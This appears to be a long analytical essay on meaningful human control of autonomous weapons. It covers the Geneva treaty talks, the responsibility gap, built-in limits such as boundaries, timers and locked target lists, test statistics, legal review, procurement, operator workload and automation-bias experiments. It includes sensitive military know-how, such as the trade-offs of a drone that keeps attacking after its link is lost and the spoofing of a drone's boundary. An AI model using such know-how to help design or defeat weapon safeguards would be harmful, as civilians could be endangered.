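The condition is hard to apply, though, because people's reasons conflict. A commander has a reason to destroy the radar, and the family living next to it has a reason to want it spared. Deciding which reason should prevail requires law or ethics from outside the account. Engineers also cannot test a weapon in every situation it might encounter, so they can only estimate how well it tracks anyone's reasons.

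### Ekelhof and the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, thought the debate paid too much attention to a single operator facing a single machine. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she looked at how armed forces carry out attacks. In a planned air strike, staff choose the target, intelligence officers study it, specialists estimate the harm to civilians, and a commander approves the strike. The pilot receives coordinates for a satellite-guided bomb and may see nothing but cloud. If control had to lie with whoever releases the weapon, this ordinary strike by a crewed aircraft would lack it. Ekelhof argues that many people share control through the whole targeting process.

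Several governments reason similarly. According to Varella's *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025), written for a disarmament group, France said at an informal consultation in May 2025 that a weapon's compliance with the law depends on the quality of the limits people set for it beforehand. Human Rights Watch objected that such limits mean less the further ahead people set them. Whether civilian harm would be excessive depends on the situation at the time of the attack.

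That objection is strongest for weapons that fly for hours out of radio contact. A headquarters can call a pilot back if civilians turn up near the target, but it cannot recall a weapon without a radio link, so the process ends at launch, however careful it was. Shared control can also leave gaps, since each person may assume somebody else has checked the rest.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing the word "control". They think the word implies machines that can do little by themselves and commanders who supervise every detail. Their model is mission command, a practice dating back to the Prussian army. The commander explains the purpose of an operation, the outcome she wants and the risk she accepts, and leaves her subordinates to work out how to achieve it. They draw on Australian military doctrine, which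 counts responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership as parts of command. Control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders.

Mission command depends on trust, and armies have reasons to trust people that don't apply to machines. A lieutenant can notice that an order no longer serves its purpose. He can refuse an unlawful order, and a court can send him to prison if he commits a crime. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts. Their proposal plausibly describes how officers would like to work with capable robots, but it is less helpful for deciding when a robot is good enough to have a subordinate's freedom.

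### Four weapons compared

Four cases make the differences easier to see: an old contact mine in a strait, a Phalanx gun in automatic mode on a warship, a Harpy searching a wide area for radars, and an officer with eight seconds to approve a target that software has picked. The authors did not rate these cases, but their conditions give fairly clear answers for most of them.

| Account | Sea mine | Ship's gun | Loitering munition | Officer with eight seconds |
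|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | No, nobody judges the individual attack | Yes, if the crew watches and can switch it off | Depends on area and flying time | No, she approves without understanding |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Only while its users know what ships to expect | Yes, if the crew knows what is nearby | Yes, if the crew knows the area well enough | No, she has too little information |
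| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No, it treats all ships alike | Mostly, since few facts matter at sea | Partly, since it detects radars but not bystanders | Depends on the software and on who understands it |
| Ekelhof | Yes at first, but less as the plan goes out of date | Yes | Yes, while the planning still fits the facts | Yes, if others have checked the target |
| Hepworth and colleagues | No, it cannot adapt to the commander's purpose | Yes, within a narrow task | Perhaps, if it can follow her purpose | Unclear, since approving a target is not commanding |

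Human control over a sea mine is lost over time. An officer who closes a strait, warns neutral ships and lays mines there knows roughly what will hit them this week, but has no idea what will sail through in ten years, when the mines may still work. Varella reports that the United States wants to keep old contact mines out of the Geneva talks because they cannot identify anything and other rules already cover them. That exclusion is legally convenient, but a good account of control should still explain what is wrong with a forgotten mine.

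The Phalanx, a ship's gun, does well on human control even though nobody has time to judge each missile. In the September 2026 talks, some states wanted people to keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore replied that no human could usefully step in when an air threat is seconds away. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway said that people must be able to apply their judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires it, and that this did not mean constant control. A Phalanx crew can do this when they switch the gun on, and again when a friendly ship or an airliner comes near. In 1991, the frigate Jarrett's gun stayed in automatic mode near another ship, the Missouri, and hit it.

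The accounts disagree more about Harpy. It detects what makes its target lawful, a hostile radar's transmissions, but it would not detect an ambulance parked beside the radar. How much this matters depends on how likely ambulances are in that area and how recently somebody checked for them. The ICRC's idea of control fits this case well. The ICRC told the September talks that people need not control the weapon directly but must control its effects in the particular attack, that is, be able to anticipate, direct and limit them.

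Only the officer approves a particular target, yet she may have the least control of all. In eight seconds she can see that the software has marked something, but she can hardly find out whether it is right. She is making a last check on other people's work if analysts have followed the vehicle for two days and the software has merely found it again. But if the software first marked the target a minute ago, nobody has judged whether it is right.

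### Judgement or control

The United States has preferred the word "judgment" to "control" from the start. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase sets no fixed minimum, and it refers to judgment about the use of force, not about the machine. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US argued that an operator might control every part of a weapon and still press the button by reflex, with hardly any judgment. That is a good objection to relying on control alone, but judgment alone is not enough either, because a commander may judge wisely and still be unable to stop a weapon that goes wrong.

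The Geneva drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the May 2025 consultation, Australia and South Africa broadly took judgement to mean deciding whether and how to use a weapon, and control to mean keeping its operation or effects in line with that decision. Australia, Brazil, Germany, Ireland, Britain and the ICRC supported the phrase. Austria and Belgium accepted it but preferred the word "meaningful".

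Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Russia called the term subjective and said it had no general relation to international law. The US objected to combining judgement and control, since states already understood each word differently. It wanted the text to spell out existing law and practical measures instead. Some supporters shared the American reading of the law. Australia said human control is a means of complying with humanitarian law, not a separate duty. Britain also accepted that the law does not expressly require human control, but called it essential for compliance.

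Drafters made one concession to this view in the December 2025 text by moving the phrase from the part on existing law to the part on rules specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. This did not satisfy the US. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March 2026 the US refused the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care", which many delegations thought too weak to protect civilians.

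By September the argument was about word order. The chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", so that "human" described only "judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase, read as a single idea, suggested that someone had to supervise the weapon continuously. Japan and Britain also supported it, and Britain said that human mechanisms are only part of the controls an army needs. Pakistan warned that the new order might suggest a machine could control itself, and Norway called even the old phrase "a major concession". Before the session, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called for the text to keep human judgement and control together. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked for "human" to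 apply to both words.

A less noticeable part of the chair's proposal may have mattered more. It said that people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", from the effects they anticipate, that the use will be lawful. Pakistan feared that this determination could replace control. A commander could meet the requirement by assessing an attack carefully and in good faith, even if he could do nothing to restrain the weapon after releasing it. Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from the ability to act. The mine in the strait illustrates Pakistan's point, since laying it carefully does not help the captain who hits it years later. Norway added that the law sometimes requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Israel found the chair's sentence too strict because it might require a person to make a determination for each use.

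Hours before the experts adopted their report, Turkey said for the record that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript. The following week, Russia called human control important for compliance with the law but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The older phrase is still used outside the report, as in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement to the November review conference that calls on states to preserve "meaningful human control". With two more years of talks ahead, the wording may change again.

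### The responsibility gap

One reason to want human control is that it leaves someone to answer for a wrongful death. Andreas Matthias, a philosopher, argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn could leave nobody:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if he can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. A machine that goes on learning in use changes the rules it follows, so neither its maker nor its user can fully predict or control it.
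3. Nobody, therefore, is responsible for some of the things it does.

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft, run by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To fight a war justly, someone must be responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The candidates are the machine's designers, the commander who sent it and the machine itself.
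3. The designers are not responsible if they warned that it might attack the wrong target, or if its choice went beyond anything they had built into it.
4. The commander did not make or determine the choice either, so it would be unfair to blame him.
5. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
6. Nobody is responsible, therefore, and it is wrong to use such a machine.

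The fourth premise is doubtful for the weapons armies have now. Harpy does not form its own plans, and the crew that launches it knows what it will look for. Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that commanders can be responsible for what even an autonomous machine does, because they decide whether to deploy it. This seems right when they know the risk. A commander who has read that half of a classifier's alarms over a certain village are false can hardly claim to be surprised if the weapon hits a tractor there. Blame is harder to assign if the weapon did well in fair tests and then made a mistake that nobody had reason to expect.

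Designers can be responsible for some of these mistakes. If a company trained its software only on pictures taken in summer and sold it for use in snow, the company is at fault. But suing it may be difficult, because in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over design defects if they had followed reasonably precise government specifications and warned of the dangers they knew about.

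In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared autonomous weapons to bridges. Engineers cannot build a bridge that will never fail, so a society decides how much risk to tolerate. If a bridge fails even though everyone met the standard, nobody may be to blame, but people are still responsible for the standard. For weapons, governments would have to set a tolerable rate of wrongful deaths, and makers would have to meet it. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because people who cross a bridge usually belong to the society that set its standard, while the people an autonomous weapon endangers often live in another country.

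States can also be held responsible for the harm. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no individual meant to commit them. Compensation would help victims and give states a reason to buy better weapons, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks a person must be found guilty of a wrongful killing. Victims would also still need a court that could hear a claim against a foreign state.

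Sparrow's argument depends heavily on its first premise. Artillery shells with faulty fuses fall short and kill civilians, sometimes through no one's fault, yet few people conclude that all artillery is unjust. Sparrow could reply that the shell's failure was an accident, whereas the aircraft in his example made a choice. That distinction may hold for the aircraft, but it is much weaker for a camera that mistakes a tractor for a truck.

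The gap in criminal law is more concrete. The International Criminal Court's treaty generally requires intent and knowledge, so a commander who was merely careless with an autonomous weapon might escape conviction. The same is true of careless shelling, but autonomous weapons could make such cases more common. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the Geneva talks that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That seems too strong, since a state can pay compensation for a weapon that nobody controlled, but it is more convincing about individual guilt. Blaming the officer with eight seconds would be easy, but it would be unfair if the army had given her no way to check the target.

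### Whether the phrase is too vague

Critics say the phrase is too vague to bind anyone, because every state could declare that its own weapons are under meaningful control. Liu and Xu, who favour the idea, concede that it has no agreed definition and that its unclear meaning makes it hard to use in a law. The term "context-appropriate" could make this worse, because each army describes its own context. South Korea asked in 2025 for at least a footnote or a page of explanation.

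Supporters answer that law often works with such standards. Courts in many countries decide whether a driver took reasonable care without a statute that lists every mistake. Humanitarian law forbids "excessive" civilian harm and requires "feasible" precautions without setting a number for either. Article 36 told the same 2025 consultation that its phrase was an "overarching shorthand" which more specific obligations would have to fill in. The US replied that a shorthand would add confusion. Human Rights Watch said in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the choice of term mattered less than what it described.

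The comparison with careful driving is somewhat too favorable to the phrase "meaningful human control". "Reasonable care" has a fairly clear meaning because judges have applied it to a great many accidents and published their reasons. Courts rarely examine air strikes, and the military that carried out the strike usually holds the evidence. The Additional Protocol has banned excessive harm since 1977, but international courts have still said little about how much harm is excessive. A general duty of human control would probably develop just as slowly.

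More specific rules could bind sooner. The ICRC pointed out in September that even the detailed measures in the draft set no maximum area or running time. Norway wanted to restore a limit on the number of engagements before a person has to renew the authorisation. An inspector with access to the records could count the targets a weapon had attacked without a new order, which is much easier than deciding whether somebody's control over it had been meaningful.

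## How control is built in before a weapon is released

Limits on where and how long a weapon can operate, a locked target list, and a timer that disarms the warhead can all keep working without anyone watching, even after the radio link is lost. But they depend on someone having foreseen, before launch, what the weapon would encounter.

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS lists most of these measures as things that states "should" take. It also contains a firmer rule that forbids using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. The experts changed the text before adopting it in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, Austria complained that important paragraphs were missing and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The earlier draft is still a useful list of measures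 that engineers and commanders can take.

### Limits on target, area, time and number

The ICRC (2026) wants states to use autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature". A tank or an air-defence radar is military by nature, while a house or a bridge becomes a lawful target only because of its location or how an army uses it. A camera can recognise a house but cannot detect that an army has moved a headquarters into the cellar. The ICRC also wants a ban on systems designed or used to target people directly. It repeated that call after the November conference, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

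Even a weapon with a short target list can select the wrong vehicle. Both armies in Ukraine use the MT-LB, a Soviet-designed tracked carrier that hauls ammunition and sometimes evacuates the wounded. A target profile for the MT-LB would fit the enemy's carriers, the attacker's own, and any carrying wounded soldiers.

To see what a limit on area achieves, suppose a drone is hunting military trucks over farmland. There are 0.2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre that look enough like its targets to confuse the software, and the drone has a 2 per cent chance of attacking each one. Over 25 square kilometres, the expected number of wrongful attacks is

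0.2 × 25 × 0.02 = 0.1,

or one in every ten missions. Over 4 square kilometres it is

0.2 × 4 × 0.02 = 0.016,

or about one in 60. But the smaller box helps only if the army already has some idea where the trucks are. If it has to search the other 21 square kilometres as well, in boxes of the same size, the total climbs back to 0.1.

This sum also treats the civilian vehicles as parked. Suppose a road crosses the smaller area and brings in one new lookalike an hour:

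| Search | Lookalikes met | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km², brief pass | 5 | 0.1 |
| 4 km², brief pass | 0.8 | 0.016 |
| 4 km² with the road, one hour | 1.8 | 0.036 |
| 4 km² with the road, six hours | 6.8 | 0.136 |

Six hours over the small box are therefore riskier than a quick pass over the large one. A circling drone may also scan the same tractor repeatedly. If each of ten scans carried an independent 2 per cent chance of an attack, the tractor would have an 18 per cent chance of being attacked.

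The expected number can also rise above the average of 0.2 when vehicles cluster. If twenty farm vehicles stand in one village inside the box on market day, it would be 0.4. The 2 per cent may also be badly wrong for a locally popular make of tractor. The calculation leaves out civilians near a real military truck, whom a correct attack could kill, and counts a full bus the same as an empty van.

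A limit on the number of attacks stops a weapon from repeating a mistake, though it doesn't make the first attack correct. A drone that blows itself up can attack only once, but a robot with a machine gun and 500 rounds has no such built-in limit. The limit has to apply to the whole authorised operation, since an army could otherwise release a hundred drones with one attack each.

All these limits depend on the weapon correctly measuring its position and running time. The Mark 24 torpedo of the Second World War kept away from surface ships by measuring its own depth, which an enemy could hardly falsify. A drone's map boundary is easier to defeat. If false satellite signals shift its calculated position by 3 kilometres, the drone may search the wrong village while calculating that it is inside its boundary. It can compare its calculated position with the ground below and break off when the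 two disagree, but this check may fail over snow or identical fields.

### Keeping the mission fixed

Under the December draft, a weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch interpreted the version under discussion in September to mean that only a person can change the targets and the mission.

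Engineers can store the target list, the boundary and the minimum match required for a target in memory that the rest of the software can read but not overwrite. They can also freeze the recognition software before take-off. With these settings locked, a drone could still fly round a storm, but it could not change its mission by accepting poorer matches when its battery runs low.

Groups of drones are harder to judge. If one drone spots a convoy and sends its position to ten others, those ten fly to a place no person chose, even though none of them has changed its settings. The word "significantly" is too vague to show whether this is allowed.

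Learning in the field undermines controls built in before release. Two drones may leave the factory with identical software, but if each keeps learning from what it sees, they can behave differently within a month, and nobody will have tested either new version. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, points out that even comprehensive testing has limits when a system can keep learning throughout its life.

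Frozen software slowly goes out of date as the enemy changes its camouflage. One compromise is to retrain it at base and load the new version between missions. This satisfies the ban because people make the change, but what the new version identifies as a truck may differ just as much as if the software had changed itself.

### Switching off and self-destruction

Under the draft, states should make sure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A drone without a radio could therefore meet this provision with only a timer that deactivates it.

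An operator needs a communications link to call off a drone, so the designer has to decide what the drone does if the link drops. If it breaks off the attack, anyone with a strong enough jammer can stop it. If it carries on, the operator can't stop it for the rest of the flight. Armies that bought terminal guidance to get past jamming will usually want the drone to carry on.

Automatic devices avoid this problem, but some of them fail. The rules for landmines therefore require a backup. Under a 1996 protocol to the same convention that governs the Geneva talks, at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. The backup, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 of all the mines scattered can still work after 120 days.

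Drones would need much shorter timers, set in minutes or hours. A drone that destroys itself still falls to the ground, and one that only disarms itself leaves explosives that a farmer could find, so commanders need to plan where the flight ends as carefully as where the drone searches. They can route it so that its time runs out over a lake or an empty field, although wind or navigation errors could carry it elsewhere.

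### What testing can prove

Figures such as the 2 per cent in the farmland example should come from testing. But a small failure rate is hard to establish, even if the weapon passes every test.

Suppose the weapon wrongly attacks a civilian vehicle with probability p each time it meets one. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Statisticians look for the p at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time, and treat higher failure rates as implausible. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives, for small p,

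p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a weapon completes 100 trials without a failure, testers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3 per cent. A weapon that fails 3 per cent of the time would still pass all 100 trials about one time in twenty.

Testers would need about 150 trials without a wrongful attack, a manageable number, to support the 2 per cent rate in the example. They would need 3,000 to support 0.1 per cent and 30,000 to support 0.01 per cent. A single wrongful attack in n trials raises the upper limit on the rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so 3,000 trials with one wrongful attack would support only a rate below about 0.16 per cent.

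The trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three thousand frames from one video of one tractor are closer to a single trial than to 3,000. Ten kinds of civilian vehicle, four seasons, three kinds of light, five kinds of weather and four kinds of ground make 2,400 combinations, and testing each one 150 times would take 360,000 trials. Software that handles a van in rain and a tractor in snow will often handle a van in snow, so testers need not try every combination, but the 3/n bound doesn't cover the ones they skip.

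The December draft recommends realistic simulations, which make millions of trials affordable and reveal many errors. However, these trials measure how the software behaves in the simulator. If the camera software processes simulated snow differently from real snow, running more trials will not correct the result.

An enemy also chooses situations deliberately. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that recognition software mistakes it for a military transport. If such a trick works once, it may work every time. He warns that when developers cannot explain why a system tells fighters from civilians so well in tests, its good record may be "more luck than judgement".

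### Legal review

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The British campaign group Article 36 took its name from this provision.

Reviewers first establish whether Article 36 applies. They then look for a rule that specifically bans or restricts the weapon. If none exists, they apply general rules such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks. They assess the weapon's normal or expected use and need not consider every possible misuse. Article 36 does not specify who must conduct the review. Some states have standing committees, but a single official or a commander with a legal adviser can also do it. Buchan doubts that a commander's review would be adequate for artificial intelligence, because people at the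 front may lack the technical knowledge and cannot easily question the engineers.

The review can cover more than the weapon itself. Buchan would include Lavender, an Israeli system that marks suspected members of armed groups as potential targets, even though people make the final decision. He counts it as a means of warfare because it directly affects the army's ability to attack. He also counts attacking with drone swarms as a method that needs its own review. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so software that merely recommends targets might go unreviewed there.

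More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out legal reviews. These include the United States and Israel, which have not joined the protocol and do not accept that Article 36 binds them. Buchan takes the count from a 2019 article, and Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at SIPRI, gave the same figure for states with a formal review mechanism. The true number may be higher because reviews tend to be secret, and it may have risen since then. The secrecy also means outsiders can rarely tell whether a review was thorough or just a formality.

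Cost is another obstacle. SIPRI (2015) found that reviewing weapons with autonomous functions requires complex performance tests, technical expertise and a lot of money, and argued that states therefore have a strong incentive to share information. France has proposed that states exchange review procedures and develop best practices together. This would help a small state learn what to ask, but it would still have to do its own review. A state cannot rely solely on the maker's assurances or another state's approval, even when it buys a weapon already in service elsewhere.

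Software updates are the hardest part of weapons reviews. The December draft calls for a new review when a change significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or affects its expected results. Buchan similarly asks for one after any "material" change. Turning software that defends a state's own network into software that attacks the enemy's would count, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Australia goes further and plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, which Buchan thinks Article 36 does not require.

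A retrained classifier falls between his two examples. It has the same job as before but may make different mistakes. The bound of 3/n applies only to the version the testers tried, so the old tests no longer support the same claim. If developers update the software every week and the army wants to keep the failure rate below 0.1 per cent, someone has to run 3,000 new trials a week or show that the change could not have mattered. Reusing the same trials takes less work, but developers may gradually tune the software to pass them.

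### Conditions and training

A review may approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately when driving slowly over firm ground in good weather, but much less accurately when driving fast over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer of such a vehicle can give commanders a checklist. For systems whose makers cannot show that they are predictable, Buchan suggests stricter conditions, such as defensive use only or direct human control at all times. If those conditions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to keep the weapon off the battlefield.

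A checklist works only if the people using the weapon know it, understand the reasons for it and follow it under fire. The commander of Buchan's vehicle will be most tempted to drive fast when someone is shooting at it. Designers could instead lock the gun above a certain speed. The lock would work even if the crew forgot their training, but its speed sensor may fail, and a desperate crew may find a way round it.

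The December draft asks for training in what autonomous functions can and cannot do in the expected circumstances. Legal advisers have to be included, because without this training they cannot tell whether a planned use falls within the review or needs a new one. Training also goes out of date with each software update. A crew that learned to distrust the software in fog may still distrust it after an update has fixed the fault, or may trust it at dusk even though the same update made it less reliable then.

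The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has developed a field manual for this kind of preparation. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the manual applies humanitarian law to realistic situations on land, at sea and in the air, with questions to guide a state's legal analysis. UNIDIR also ran four workshops for delegates during the final session of the Geneva talks, using scenarios from its collection. Such exercises can show a commander that she does not know how many civilian vehicles are in her search area, but they cannot set the limit she should accept.

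### Control through procurement

As with artificial limbs, buyers have a large say in which of these controls makers build. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI study, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that buying a weapon is also a way to carry out legal and political commitments. They draw on policy documents, a closed workshop, and interviews with officials and other experts.

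They recommend that states build their commitments into the procurement process, publish what they expect from suppliers, and discuss procurement in international talks on military AI. The early stages of procurement are the most useful. When a ministry writes its requirements, it can turn a general principle into something testable. The contract can then specify what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. They suggest specifying details such as acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing protocols.

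For the truck-hunting drone, a contract might require fewer than one attack per 1,000 encounters with civilian lookalikes. The maker would have to show this in 3,000 trials without such an attack, using images the ministry had not shared, and repeat the trials with new images after every update to the recognition software. The contract could also require a locked boundary and a record of every target the drone considered. Under such terms, the ministry could refuse to pay for a drone that is excellent at finding trucks but also attacks tractors.

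The ministry needs its own testers for this, because a supplier has an interest in favourable results. Goussac and Boulanin stress that states need an independent capacity to check suppliers' claims. They list obstacles to this, including officials' lack of technical knowledge, opaque software, commercial secrets and products that keep changing. Guidance modules that fit many kinds of drone are also harder to test, because a test on a slow quadcopter with a good camera is poor evidence about a fast fixed-wing drone with a worse camera.

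Many armed forces are under pressure to buy faster. Traditional procurement can take decades, which is far too slow for software. The American F-35 fighter went from first concept in the mid-1990s to first deliveries in 2011. Goussac and Boulanin think that buying in small, repeated steps could improve human control as well as speed, if somebody is accountable for the decision at each step. They found it hard to establish whether states that have sped up their buying make somebody accountable in this way.

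## How supervision fails: time, numbers and misplaced trust

Armed forces set limits before launch and also rely on supervision, in which a person watches a machine and approves or stops its attacks. That person may have too little time to understand what is happening or too many machines to follow, and may also misjudge whether a machine is right.

### Seconds to decide

Suppose a warship's radar stands 20 metres above the sea and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. Because the Earth curves, the radar cannot detect the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away. The crew wants to hit it at least 8 kilometres out, and the interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes 67 seconds to cover the 20 kilometres in between, which leaves the crew 57 seconds to detect it, identify it and decide. At 850 metres a second, about two and a half times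 the speed of sound, they have 13 seconds. Crews often have less time than this, because waves clutter the radar picture and delay detection.

People can press a button within about a quarter of a second of a signal they expect, but working out what a signal means takes much longer. Some of the best measurements come from research on automated cars. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take back control. But drivers can take the wheel before they understand the traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the scene. People placed the other cars more accurately with longer viewing, up to 7 to 12 seconds, and their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

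If a ship's crew also needs 12 seconds, it has 45 seconds left against the slower missile and one against the faster. This comparison is rough, because sailors train for this moment but may also have to consult each other and rule out an airliner. Thirteen seconds is enough time for a crew to stop an attack, but hardly enough to find out whether it should.

The same crew may have watched an empty screen for hours beforehand. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied this problem for wartime radar operators, asked people to watch a clock hand for rare double jumps. He reported in 1948 that they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A supervisor who usually has nothing to do is therefore poorly prepared when a decision is needed within seconds.

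### How many machines one person can supervise

Engineers call the number of machines one person can supervise "fan-out". Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, developed a simple way to estimate it, and Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, and her colleagues later added waiting time:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can be left alone before its performance drops too far. Interaction time (IT) is how much attention it then needs from an operator, and wait time (WT) is how long it waits for that attention. If a drone can fly by itself for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of an operator's time, she can attend to six others before it needs her again, so she can handle 120/20 + 1 = 7 drones. If each drone also waits 10 seconds, the number falls to 120/(20 + 10) + 1 = 5.

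The formula counts waiting as time taken from the operator. This is reasonable if she spends those seconds reading the screen to work out where the drone is and what it was doing. It is less reasonable if the drone is circling while she finishes with another drone.

Seven drones is also an upper limit, because at 20 seconds each they fill the whole 140-second cycle and leave the operator no pause. Cummings's experiments suggest that performance falls once people are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time, which here would mean a limit of five drones even without any waiting.

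The calculation also assumes that the drones need attention one at a time, but in an attack they may all need it at once. If all seven reach the target area together and need approval, the last one waits 120 seconds. At 25 metres a second, it flies 3 kilometres in that time.

An army that wants each operator to control more drones can build drones that need less supervision, or it can have operators spend less time on each decision. Cutting the interaction time from 20 seconds to 5 raises the fan-out from 7 to 25 drones per operator. The operator still formally approves every attack but has a quarter of the time to check each one.

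### Swarm trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested large swarms in a programme called OFFSET, which ended with a field experiment in late 2021. The programme aimed for swarms of up to 250 small drones and ground robots working in mock towns. A person chose a tactic, such as surrounding a building, and software assigned robots to it, so nobody steered them one by one.

In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) used body sensors to estimate how hard their swarm commander was working. Their answer was a qualified yes. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the missions still succeeded.

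That commander had plenty of help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by another OFFSET team, lists five roles. The commander followed events on a screen without directly commanding the swarm, and an operator turned the mission plan into tactics. A "swarm health engineer" watched the radio network and the condition of individual robots, and could command single machines if the operator asked. A field operations officer and support staff kept the robots running. OFFSET is good evidence that one person can direct the movements of a hundred robots. But nobody had to judge a hundred possible targets, and the robots searched for coded markers that stood in for people and hazards.

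A newer experiment came closer to testing how well people watch drones. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and viewers had to name its colour. When the number of drones changed by two or four from one clip to the next, accuracy hardly changed. After an increase of eight or more, viewers were less accurate than when they were already used to the larger number. Several said they felt stressed or panicked when the number suddenly rose.

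The viewers were civilians working online, and in practice software could report a missing drone automatically. But the result suggests a weakness in planning by averages. An operator who copes well with 8 drones, and could cope with 16, may do badly just after she takes over a colleague's 8. Hunt and colleagues also point out that the number an operator can manage depends so heavily on the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour that no single figure would be useful.

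### Experiments on misplaced trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is right.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested both tendencies in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In some rounds the advice was wrong.

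People who knew least about artificial intelligence were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this overtrust levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make soldiers less careful if it removes their suspicion without teaching them what goes wrong.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. The public switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 9.0 per cent of all the easier rounds with an algorithm, including those in which its advice was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 18 and 8 per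 cent after adjustment for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI.

The cadets also rightly took testing into account. They changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but whether it was human made little difference. The description of testing hardly affected the matched civilians.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but they do not claim to have proved it. The public sample dates from 2022 and the cadets' answers from 2025, when far more people had used AI. The cadets also identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure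 seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the algorithm.

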